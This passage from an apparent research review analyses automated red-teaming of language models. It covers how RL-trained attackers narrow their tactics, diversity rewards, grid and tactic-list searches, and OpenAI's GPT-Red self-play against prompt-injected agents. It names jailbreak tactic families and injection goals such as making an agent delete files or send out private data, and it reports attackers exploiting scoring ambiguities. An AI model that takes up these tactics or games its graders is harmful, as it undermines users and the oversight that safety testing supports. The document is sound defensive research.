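Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the messages for goal $b$ after $u$ updates, and $d_b(0)$ is that average before training. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker's messages are as spread out as they were before training. Since the measure only compares messages written for the same goal, an attacker can't raise its score by changing the subject, as it could with some other embedding measures.

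In run 2, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137. The ADR was therefore 0.137/0.228, or about 0.60, so the attacker had lost about 40% of its original spread. The other two runs ended at nearly the same level.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after 24 updates | 73% | 58% | 81% |
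| Final message length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Final share of successes using hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

First-try success is the share of the 26 goals that an attacker reached with the first of its eight messages against the original, untrained target. With all eight messages, every trained attacker reached every goal.

In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in run 1 and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2 it peaked at 1.66 after the second update. A researcher who had stopped during those early updates would have concluded that training makes an attacker more varied.

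Tava had decided in advance to count an ADR as a real reduction if its whole confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. No run met this standard at the scheduled checks after rounds 4 and 8, but all three met it after round 12. Tava ended training there, partly because of the budget, after seeing that all three runs had just dropped below the threshold. Stopping at such a moment tends to exaggerate the fall. A separate batch of messages from the final attackers gave ADRs of 0.61 to 0.63, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky sample, but it's less clear what more training would have done.

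### Which tactic families grew

Tava also sorted the successful training attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three batches of each run to 63.2% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content in a form such as a translation, a list or computer code, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%. Role play fell from 3.9% to 2.2%, and authority claims from 0.7% to 0.0%.

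Role play and format transformation produced more successes in the late batch than in the early one, even though their shares fell, so the attacker didn't necessarily become worse at these tactics. Each batch contained about 13,800 attempts, but total successes rose from 541 to 5,616. Successful role play increased from about 21 messages to about 124, and successful format transformation from about 288 to about 880. Their shares fell because hypothetical framing grew much faster, from about 78 successes to about 3,550.

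Authority claims nearly disappeared, but they had only about four successes to begin with. That is too few to show that training eliminated an effective tactic, and the attacker may have rarely used it.

The runs also differed more than the pooled figures suggest. By the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1 but 32% in run 3, where contextual manipulation, which surrounds the request with a harmless backstory, made up another 30%. The two runs still had almost the same ADR, so an attacker that keeps several families can lose about as much spread as one that settles on a single family.

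Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used the same models, and its records come close to the test suggested earlier, of what an attacker writes without any feedback. Hypothetical framing made up about 5% of the untrained attacker's messages and later reached about 60% in one version of the training. Training therefore greatly increased the attacker's use of a family of tactics it already had. The attacker might still have found a new tactic within that family, but neither study looked for one.

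The family labels couldn't have revealed a new family. A program compared each message's embedding with those of seven short descriptions and gave the message the label of the closest one, or "Other" if no similarity reached 0.25. No success in the early or late batches was labelled "Other". The cut-off was probably too low to exclude much, since even attacks on different goals had an average similarity of about 0.77 with this embedding model.

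### Whether the target's training causes the narrowing

In self-play, the target learns to refuse attacks that have worked before. This could cause narrowing by leaving the attacker fewer and fewer approaches that still work. To test this, Tava trained three attackers from the same starting point with the same random seed. The first faced a target that trained alongside it, as before. The second faced a frozen target. The third also faced a target in training, but Tava halved the attacker's learning rate, so each update changed the attacker less.

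| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Halved learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The success rates are shares of all the test messages, scored against the original target in every case.

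The attacker facing the frozen target also narrowed, so narrowing doesn't require training the target, though training it seems to have delayed the narrowing. After 12 updates, the attacker with the co-trained target had kept 89% of its spread, compared with 50% for the one with the frozen target, but after 24 updates there was little difference. The delay may occur because a changing target keeps making the attacker's most common approach less reliable, so the attacker keeps using other approaches for a while.

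The evidence for this delay is fairly weak because there was only one run of each kind. The first two runs in the table had identical settings until the target's first training session, which came after the second attacker update. By then their ADRs already differed by 0.16, so chance alone can produce sizeable gaps early in training. The attacker facing the frozen target also made two very large early updates, which may have caused it to narrow sooner. Still, its ADR after 12 updates was 0.496, well below the range of 0.70 to 0.89 for the four runs with a co-trained target at the normal learning rate.

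Halving the learning rate appears to preserve variety, but this is partly because the attacker had learned less. After 12 updates it had lost almost no spread, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded. Tava also compared the attackers when 40% to 50% of their attacks were succeeding. At that level, ADR averaged 0.93 with the co-trained target, 0.68 with the frozen one and 0.75 with the halved learning rate. Each average comes from only one to four measurements, too few to rank the attackers reliably, but the results do show that slower training did not guarantee more variety at the same level of success.

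Tava had planned only the first 12 updates and extended the runs after seeing the results. The final figures, including the almost identical results for the first two attackers, are therefore exploratory.

### Why the reward is the main suspect

If the target's training isn't necessary, the cause may be how the attacker learns from success. Tava compared the distances between successful attacks with the distances between all the attacks written for the same goals. If success had nothing to do with an attack's content, the successful attacks would be a random sample and about as spread out as the rest. They were less spread out in all 72 updates of the three original runs. In the three later runs, the distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all attacks. The difference was present from the first update, before the attacker's range of attacks had narrowed.

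This suggests that the reward causes the narrowing, because each update makes successful attacks more likely. If those attacks already resemble each other, the attacker's messages become less varied. The next batch then contains more messages of the same kind, which can also earn the reward.

The attackers' opening words fit this account. By the last few updates with the co-trained target, 83% to 88% of the messages in each batch began with the same four words. Late in training, messages with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other openings. With the frozen target, the success rates were 60% and 47%. As in the example of the story and the professor, the attacker had mostly abandoned alternatives that still worked about half the time.

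Attacks that resembled earlier successful ones were also more likely to succeed. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous batch. Over the first 12 updates, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier attack had succeeded. This was equally true with the frozen target.

The large advantage given to a lone success could also have caused the narrowing. In the three original runs, groups with only one success supplied between 45% and 66% of all the positive advantage during the first three updates, but less than 8% during the last three, when the attackers were still narrowing. These groups might have set the direction early on, but they can't easily explain why the decline continued.

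None of this proves that the reward caused the narrowing. Tava never changed the reward, so these attackers can't be compared with any trained under a different one. Tava also didn't measure whether an update made the winning messages more likely. Some of those messages couldn't have affected the update through the reward, because every attack in their group succeeded and their advantage was therefore zero.

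The winners' spread also doesn't predict how quickly an attacker's spread will shrink. If every update replaced the whole pool with copies of its winners, and the winners always had 80% of the pool's spread, less than 1% of the original spread would remain after 24 updates. The attackers kept between half and three-quarters of it. Most of the variation in each batch must therefore survive an update or return through random sampling.

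One of Tava's results fits the proposed explanation poorly. If the reward drives the attacker towards successful families, a family that is over-represented among the winners should become more common in the next batch. This correlation was close to zero in the three original runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) but higher in the later runs (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The families may be too coarse to show the effect, since an attacker can copy a winning opening or scenario without changing its mix of families.

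It's also unclear why some attacks succeeded more often than others. The target may have been especially vulnerable to them, or the judge may have counted too many of their results as harmful. One classifier scored all the attacks in Tava's experiments, and no person checked its decisions. If it tended to mistake dark fiction for real instructions, the attacker would have learned to request fiction whether or not the responses contained anything useful. Such errors are less likely to be the whole explanation because Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also turned to fiction when trained with a different judge and target. But the attackers in both sets of experiments were Qwen models, so the preference for fiction may partly come from that family.

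Tava's results do count against some more technical explanations. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 attacks, which was about as varied as the full set. The attacker with the halved learning rate still narrowed, even though it made only small updates. The most direct next step would be an experiment that changed only the reward.

### How much of the loss is a loss of tactics

An ADR of about 0.62 doesn't mean that the attackers lost 38% of their tactics, because an embedding mostly reflects what an attack is asking for. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on 50 goals using two embedding models and two lists of strategies. Using different strategies for the same goal lowered the similarity between two attacks by only 0.07 to 0.13, while using the same strategy for different goals lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

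The distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.35 to 0.45 when their strategies differed and 0.28 to 0.32 when their strategies matched. If an attacker went from using a different strategy in every message to using the same one in all of them, the average distance between its messages would therefore fall to roughly 71% to 81% of its original value. In Tava's three original runs, it fell to between 60% and 64%. The embedding models and the messages were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a change of strategy probably can't account for the whole decline. The attackers' messages must also have become more alike in other ways, such as their scenarios, format or phrasing.

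Tava's data contain more direct evidence of this. In one of the three runs, the mix of families became more even during training, yet the average distance between messages that shared both a family and a goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130. This attacker would therefore seem to have become more varied to someone counting families, but less varied to someone using ADR.

Some of the decline also comes from longer messages. With this embedding model, long messages tend to look more similar to each other than short ones do, even before training. In the original runs, the attackers' messages grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their starting length. When Tava compared only messages of similar length, ADR after 24 updates rose from between 0.60 and 0.64 to between 0.67 and 0.72. In the later runs, the same kind of adjustment raised ADR from 0.552 to 0.68 with the co-trained target, from 0.519 to 0.57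 with the frozen target, and from 0.705 to 0.84 with the halved learning rate. Length may explain about half of the apparent loss for the attacker with the halved learning rate. The adjustments are imprecise because many of the trained attackers' messages fell into the longest category, which has no upper limit.

A measure of word overlap shows no comparable fall. In the later study, Tava broke the messages into three-word sequences and measured how few of them two messages for the same goal shared. This distance started at 0.95 out of 1 and never moved more than 4% from there. That doesn't rule out the messages becoming alike, because two paraphrases of the same attack may share hardly any three-word sequences, so the measure was already close to its maximum. A shared opening also barely changes the measure, since four identical words contain only two such sequences. The result does show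 that the attackers weren't sending near-copies of one message, but they could have been using the same tactic in different words.

Someone who read a sample of messages from before and after training could distinguish these possibilities much better than either measure can, especially if they had a detailed list of tactics and could add new ones. Neither study includes this check.

### What narrowing costs the developer

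Tava's experiments used small open models and single messages. In a conversation, an attacker has other options, such as building up to a request gradually, and a better-defended target might not have one weakness that attackers can exploit for almost every goal. Under those conditions, the attackers might keep more variety in their methods, or they might settle on something other than fiction.

A target trained against a narrow attacker may also remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target against their 14-billion-parameter attacker and then tested it on attacks from other sources. Its failure rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%, on human-written jailbreaks that ask the model to take on an unrestricted persona. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference,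 though they didn't train another target against a more varied version of the same attacker.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with prompt injection. The team studied two GRPO attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which are rewarded mainly for getting an agent to carry out a planted task. Both kept reusing a few strategies, despite measures designed to keep their wording varied. Against a small Qwen agent, PISmith succeeded in 69% of its training attempts and RL-Hammer in 33%. The team then retrained the agent on each attacker's successes and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's attacks, but only 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

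The two attackers differ in several ways, and He and colleagues attribute only part of this gap to the attackers' focus on success. Still, a developer who chose the attacker with the higher success rate would have got the less robust agent.

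## Attackers rewarded for variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried remedies that adjusted how evenly an attacker spreads its probability over the next word. Other researchers have rewarded the attacker for writing messages unlike its earlier ones, or built a search that forces it to. The best-known of these methods date from 2024. The models they targeted are now outdated, but later systems still borrow their rules for what a new message must differ from.

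### A bonus for unfamiliar messages

An ordinary reward gives an attacker no reason to keep looking once it has a message that works. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added one. They trained their attacker to maximise the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x).$$

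Here $x$ is the attacker's message, $y$ is the target's reply, and $R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply is. The KL term is the familiar penalty for drifting from the starting model. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which favours messages that the attacker itself considered unlikely. The last two terms are the novelty bonus. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls when the message shares short word sequences with earlier ones, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls when its embedding is close to theirs:

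$$B_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in X} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big),$$

where $\phi$ gives a message's embedding and $X$ contains every message the attacker has written so far in training. An attacker asking for the flattering note would earn less each time it cited the professor of ethics. It could recover the bonus by turning to the deadline, but also by asking about a cake or by using different vocabulary.

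In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model attacked another copy of GPT-2 by adding a few words to the opening of a film review, which the target then continued. The attacker rewarded for variety drew about as many toxic replies as one trained without that reward, and its messages were much more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, attackers rewarded for variety also drew more toxic replies than those without the reward. Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two things they had rewarded, so the gain in variety mainly shows that the attackers learned what they were trained to do. They also tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's replies, but it did little to vary the attacks, since an attacker can draw different replies by repeating old messages.

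*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses of this kind, which compare a message's meaning with a stored history, encourage diversity at first but work less well as training continues. One possible reason is that after many thousands of messages, every new message is similar to some old ones and different from others, so the summed similarity hardly distinguishes a new approach from a repeated one.

### A grid of styles and risks

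*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a search to produce varied attacks, without changing the attacker's weights. The program keeps one attack in each cell of a 100-cell grid, which pairs ten categories of risk with ten attack styles. The styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects.

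At each step, the program takes a random attack from the grid and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A model rewrites the attack for the new risk and then for the new style, guided by human-written examples of each style. If the result shares too many word sequences with the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers, and a judge compares this reply with its reply to the destination cell's current attack. The cell then holds whichever attack drew the more harmful reply.

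After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models. But a full grid can contain fewer than 100 different attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the check on shared word sequences, the success rate rose to 99%, but the score for overlap between attacks rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused a few strong messages in many cells.

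The cell labels are also less informative than they look. The program files each attack under the risk and style it told the model to write for, and no classifier confirms that the attack matches. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design because classifiers make mistakes and because fixing the category in advance keeps the model from skipping whole categories. However, an attack filed under misspellings might succeed for some other reason.

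People fix the categories in such grids in advance. Rawat and colleagues saw this as a limit, and Samvelyan and colleagues also acknowledge it, suggesting that later versions might find their own categories. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removed another limit, the rule of one attack per cell, but kept a grid of risk categories and attack styles.

### Choosing goals first and attacks second

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had one model write goals for an attacker and trained another, by reinforcement learning, to achieve them. They separated the two tasks because language models readily produce varied goals but usually fail to achieve them, while reinforcement learning makes attacks succeed but also makes them alike.

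The goals came either from a model that was given some examples and asked for a few hundred more, or from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each goal has an instruction and a criterion. For an attack planted in a web page, the instruction might be to tell the user that they have won a car, and the criterion would be that the reply mentions winning a car. The attacker gets the instruction and a plain example of an attack, which usually fails. A grading model gets the criterion as a yes-or-no question, and the attacker's reward is the probability that the grading model answers yes. One attacker can therefore train on thousands of goals without a separate classifier for each.

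During training the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. After each attempt it learns whether it succeeded and whether the message was too close to earlier ones. The full reward multiplies four scores:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and rewards staying close to the example attack. Since the examples differ from goal to goal, this keeps the attacker from sending the same message every time. $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies to the later attempts. Multiplying the scores gives an unusual message little reward if it fails, whereas adding them would still give it the diversity bonus. The reward includes a length score because attackers had made their messages look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

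The diversity score tries to ignore what an attack asks for and compare only how it asks. Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and find the directions they span. They treat these directions as the part of an embedding that concerns goals and subtract it:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)P,$$

where $P$ is the matrix that projects an embedding onto the goal directions. The score for attempt $T$ depends on the most similar earlier attempt:

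$$R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big),$$

followed by some rescaling. Because it looks for the nearest earlier attempt and doesn't add up all of them, a near-copy of one old message scores badly however different it is from the others.

To illustrate the effect, suppose three numbers represent each message, measuring how much it is about praising the poem, how much it relies on an expert, and how much it relies on urgency. The message citing the professor is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the message about the deadline is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.64, so a plain diversity score would be only 0.36. Removing the first number leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which have a similarity of 0 and a diversity score of 1. A paraphrase of the professor message would still score close to 0 when compared with the original.

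The numbers in real embeddings aren't this tidy. The subtraction leaves everything that the example attacks don't span, including tone, spelling and punctuation as well as tactics. The examples also have their own style (some address "any AI reading this"), so the subtraction probably removes a little style along with the goals.

### What the style reward achieved

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and tested them on GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts at each of 654 goals for unsafe content. The table gives averages over all ten attempts, and higher numbers mean more variety.

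| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and example only, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal criteria and example reward | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus overall diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus style diversity reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

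The attacker trained for success alone sent nearly the same message every time. The style reward restored much of the lost variety and moderately reduced success, but even the most varied trained attacker was much less varied than the untrained one. These rewards slow the narrowing described in the last section but don't reverse it. The results also varied a good deal between runs. With the novelty bonus, the success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over three runs.

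A more serious weakness of the success column is that it counts a reply as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flags it, whatever the attacker had been asked to get. The attacker with goal criteria and example reward met the criterion written for each goal 15% of the time, and the two with a diversity reward did so only 3% of the time. The training reward averaged the two judgements, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier and ignore their goals. So the separation of goals from attacks largely failed on this task. In a further comparison, with one run for each setting, the example reward increased variety much more than the goal criteria did, so some of the attackers' variety came from examples that somebody else had supplied.

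On the planted-instructions task, the goal criterion was the only measure of success, and the attackers did pursue their goals. The untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, with a style variety of 0.78. Training with goal criteria and the example reward raised success to 32% but lowered variety to 0.56. Adding the style reward raised success to 35% and variety to 0.62. The run-to-run spread in variety without the style reward was 0.15, so the increase from 0.56 to 0.62 could be chance.

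Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can score well on diversity and still be much alike. Before they added repeated attempts, they noticed that attackers with respectable diversity scores had often learned "a relatively small set of tactics". They describe the attacks produced by the novelty bonus as "fairly uniform to the human eye", although their overall variety was four times that of plain reinforcement learning. Their examples of planted instructions raise the same doubt about the style reward. On the first attempt, the attacker politely asks the model to put some extra item at the start of its reply. By the tenth, it uses the same tactic in a different tone, making the request more bluntly and adding slang or a joke. The paper prints too few of these cases to show how often this happened, but they do show that the style score rewards a change of tone.

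### Later work

Jailbreak-R1, an attacker from 2025, is trained by reinforcement learning partly to produce varied attacks, but it starts by imitating known ones. This lets it avoid the long early stage of training in which almost no attacks succeed. Because its exploration starts from documented tactics, anyone claiming that it found a new one would have to show that the tactic was missing from the attacks it imitated.

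In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) retrain the target between rounds of attack. Their attacker is trained as a generative flow network, which aims to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, so that it keeps producing several good attacks. The attacker still tended to settle on attacks that were easy to find. In one run, it produced many versions of a request for somebody's home address. Yun and colleagues therefore stop at intervals, train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its original weights, and begin another round. They train the final attacker and the final target on the pooled attacks from all the rounds.

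To test this, each method was used to attack a target trained on the other method's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31% of the time, while those of the ordinary flow network succeeded 0.07% of the time. The target's extra training added only about 6% to the running time.

This seems to conflict with Tava's finding that an attacker narrowed even when its target kept learning. But Tava's attacker kept its learned behavior from one round to the next, while Yun and colleagues reset the attacker's memory and keep its output. Each new attacker can still narrow, as long as it settles on different attacks from the one before. The reset is only a plausible explanation, because the models and training methods also differ.

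Yun and colleagues found, as Beutel and colleagues had, that embedding distance could be high while the attacks were much the same. They replaced it with a measure based on the harm categories of Llama Guard, the open safety classifier. Each attack gets a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of its category. Two such lists have a cosine distance of 0 if the categories match and 1 if they don't, so the average distance between two attacks drawn at random is

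$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of attacks in category $c$. Attacks divided evenly among four categories would score 0.75, and attacks in a single category would score 0.

That measure detects when an attacker keeps asking for home addresses, but it doesn't measure variety in tactics. An attacker would score very well by asking for ten kinds of harm with the same short story, but would get nothing for asking for a home address in ten different ways. Many of the attacks that Yun and colleagues print are plain questions about violence, privacy or prejudice, with hardly any tactic, sent to models with at most 7 billion parameters. The gain in variety was mainly in the subjects the attacker asked about, and it levelled off after five rounds.

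*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* puts most of the variety into the attacker's instructions. A much larger model writes specific examples of each goal and a list of ways to disguise a request, and the team combines these into 36,220 training prompts. The larger model proposes the disguises given only a description of the goal, so they presumably come from jailbreaks described in its training data. Adding a diversity term to the reward raised both variety and success on goals kept out of training in some runs, but other runs collapsed. Success on new goals is useful to developers who keep finding more behaviors to test for, but it doesn't show that the attacker invented new tactics, because a familiar tactic can also work on a new goal.

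### Searching a list of human tactics

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from a team at the bank Capital One, shows the difference between variety and novelty most clearly, because its tactics come from a public list. The team took 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactic descriptions from WildTeaming, which combines them at random. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, and most fail against a well-defended target.

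The Capital One system learns which combinations are worth trying. For each attempt, it draws 500 random candidates, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses both to sample a score for each candidate and picks the highest, so it may choose a combination because it looks promising or because the prediction is uncertain. The attacker, an open model called Mixtral, turns the chosen combination into a message, and the system updates the network with the judge's verdict. It also removes combinations that have already succeeded, so the network has to generalise to similar ones.

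One setting controls how much uncertainty the network allows for. The team ran an exploring version, which allowed for a lot, and an exploiting version, which allowed for little. Each version made 10,000 attempts at each target, using one tactic per message.

| | Random combination | Exploring version | Exploiting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
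| Successful attempts, Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attempts, Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| Different tactics among successes, Mistral 7B | 2,293 | 2,904 | 4,068 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks, Mistral 7B | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |

The exploring version succeeded more often than random combination without making the attacks more alike. The exploiting version succeeded far more often, but its attacks converged. The average similarity of its successful attacks against Mistral rose from 0.26 in the first 500 to 0.42 in the last 500. The attacker's weights were not being trained, so a search can narrow for much the same reason as a trained model. The search narrowed mainly by subject, towards medical and health-related requests for Llama 3, and still used a wide range of tactic descriptions.

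By a simple count, the exploiting version used 4,068 different tactics successfully against one model, but most of these describe much the same thing in different words. The team grouped the 1,414 tactics that the exploring version used successfully against Llama 3 70B and found nine families. Fictional framing, role play, obfuscation and making a request look legitimate accounted for 89% of the tactics. The team notes that the families match those WildTeaming had already reported. This is expected, because the team grouped descriptions that the system had selected from WildTeaming's list. If Mixtral added a trick of its own while writing a message, this analysis would not have detected it.

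With up to 150 attempts per goal on HarmBench, the Capital One system reached every goal against Mistral 7B and 93% against Llama 3 70B. The published figures for AutoDAN-Turbo were 98% and 67%. The team still credits AutoDAN-Turbo with learning tactics that may be new to red teaming. A developer testing whether a model resists every tactic on a long list of known ones would do better with the Capital One system than with AutoDAN-Turbo.

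### Whether a broad search reaches unlisted tactics

None of these rewards measures whether a tactic is new compared with those already documented, and neither does coverage. An attacker that invented a tactic early and then kept using it would look as narrow as Bullwinkel and colleagues' thriller writer.

A defender of these methods can reply that variety can lead to novelty, even if it doesn't measure it. An attacker that keeps varying its approach will try more tactics than one that settles on a few, and some of those tactics may not be on anyone's list. This could happen even when the program sorts attacks into a grid, because it never checks whether an attack matches its label. An unlisted tactic could sit in the cell for word play without anyone noticing. Repeatedly rewriting an attack for different purposes might also produce attacks that no one would think to ask for directly.

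Some results give this reply modest support. Samvelyan and colleagues compared their search with a version that wrote each attack from scratch and with one that only rewrote attacks within their own cells. Both did worse, so passing attacks between categories does find successes that the attacker would otherwise miss. They also trained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 attacks from earlier grids. Held-out attacks from other grids then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but a new search against the retrained model still filled its grid with attacks that worked 39% of the time, so it had found something that the training didn't cover. Some of these attacks might use an unlisted tactic, but Samvelyan and colleagues report only how many there were, not which tactics they used. The attacks may have succeeded just by rewording a known tactic such as role play.

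The 31% of attacks that got past the other method's target in Yun and colleagues' experiment are a similar case. They were new compared with what another attacker had found, which is a better comparison than with an attacker's own earlier attacks. But the two attackers differed most in the subjects they covered, and a target that has learned to refuse requests for home addresses may well answer questions about other subjects.

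The evidence against this reply comes from cases where someone read the attacks or sorted the tactics. Beutel and colleagues saw that attacks with good diversity scores used a small set of tactics, and the Capital One team found that more than a thousand tactics fell into nine known families. Neither team was searching for new tactics, and the Capital One result was nearly inevitable given the list the team started from. Still, no one in this line of work has yet pointed to a tactic that a variety reward produced and that people hadn't already described.

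An inexpensive experiment could test the reply more directly. Researchers could delete one row from the grid, such as historical scenarios, along with its examples, and see whether attacks of that kind still appear in the remaining cells. They could do the same with Capital One's list by removing every description in one family. If a broad search fails to rediscover a family that is known to work and was almost certainly in the attacker's training data, it is unlikely to discover one that nobody has written down. Even if the search does find the missing family, the attacker may only have reproduced it from that data.

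## OpenAI's GPT-Red, trained by self-play against many targets

The methods in the last section reward an attacker for variety or build variety into a search. OpenAI tried to get variety by training one attacker, GPT-Red, against many targets at once. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train attackers to look for weaknesses in its web-browsing agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. Its developers told MIT Technology Review, for *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), that it had already come up with types of attack nobody had seen before. OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, so nearly all the evidence for this claim comes from the company.

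### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red spends most of its training on prompt injection, especially the indirect kind. OpenAI built the exercises from the ordinary tasks it trains its models on, such as searching the web, handling email or fixing code. Partway through a task, the program pauses the agent and lets the attacker edit something an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. The attacker also receives a goal, such as making the agent delete a folder or send out private data.

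The attacker can try drafts on the target before submitting one, and revise them after seeing what the target did and how judge models rated the result. It can also write a program that tests many variants at once. Only the final submission earns a reward. In a preliminary test with an attacker that had no special training, revising drafts in sequence succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR had gained much less from revision.

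The program then uses a mixture of ordinary code and language models to check the final attack. It rejects any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise and gives it no reward. Without this check, the attacker would soon learn to cheat, for example by rewriting parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach. When the goal is to elicit forbidden content, the program also filters out messages that already contain the content and only ask the target to translate or reformat it, as well as messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

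In OpenAI's experiments, some tricks that worked only on the scoring program still counted as successes. In one exercise, the target was told never to output symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as a violation. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and the agent continues its task. The attacker is rewarded if it achieves its goal. The target is rewarded for ignoring the planted text and completing the user's task, so it can't do well just by refusing to work. Training updates both models, so each then faces a better opponent.

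GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

### Why OpenAI used many targets

In early experiments, OpenAI ran self-play with only one target, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, as the Microsoft attackers had. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the resulting attackers did well against the target they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to narrow their strategies.

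Several targets can discourage this if they have different weaknesses. Suppose one model writes the flattering note about the poem when the user mentions a deadline but ignores the professor of ethics, while another defers to the professor and ignores the deadline. An attacker trained only against the first model can mention the deadline every time. If it is trained against both equally often, the deadline earns a reward only half the time, and the attacker does better by learning both appeals and working out which model it is facing. Being able to try drafts on the target makes this practical.

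In one test, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks that had succeeded against each target on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

The result is evidence against the attacker having sent every target the same message, since an attack that worked on one target would then usually have worked on the others it had beaten. But attacks can fail to transfer even when the attacker hasn't found different tactics. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and in the public competition described below, many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Two attacks may also share a tactic and differ only in formatting that suits one model better than another. OpenAI reports no equivalent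 test of an attacker trained on one target, so the only evidence for the effect of using nine is its account of the early experiments.

OpenAI reports no comparison with previously documented attacks, so even if the nine targets did produce nine tactics, all nine tactics could be well known.

Training against many targets also does little to stop an attacker from settling on a tactic that works on all of them. If both models in the poem example gave in to some third appeal, the attacker could stop using the deadline and the professor. OpenAI says its most prominent discovery, the attack that imitates the target's reasoning, works reliably against a wide range of models, so an attacker might settle on it. One of OpenAI's training runs did specialise in that attack. Another specialised in fake conversations that claim to override the target's instructions, and a third in short messages that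 exploit ambiguities. OpenAI may have steered these runs, but they show that a trained attacker of this type can still end up relying mainly on one method.

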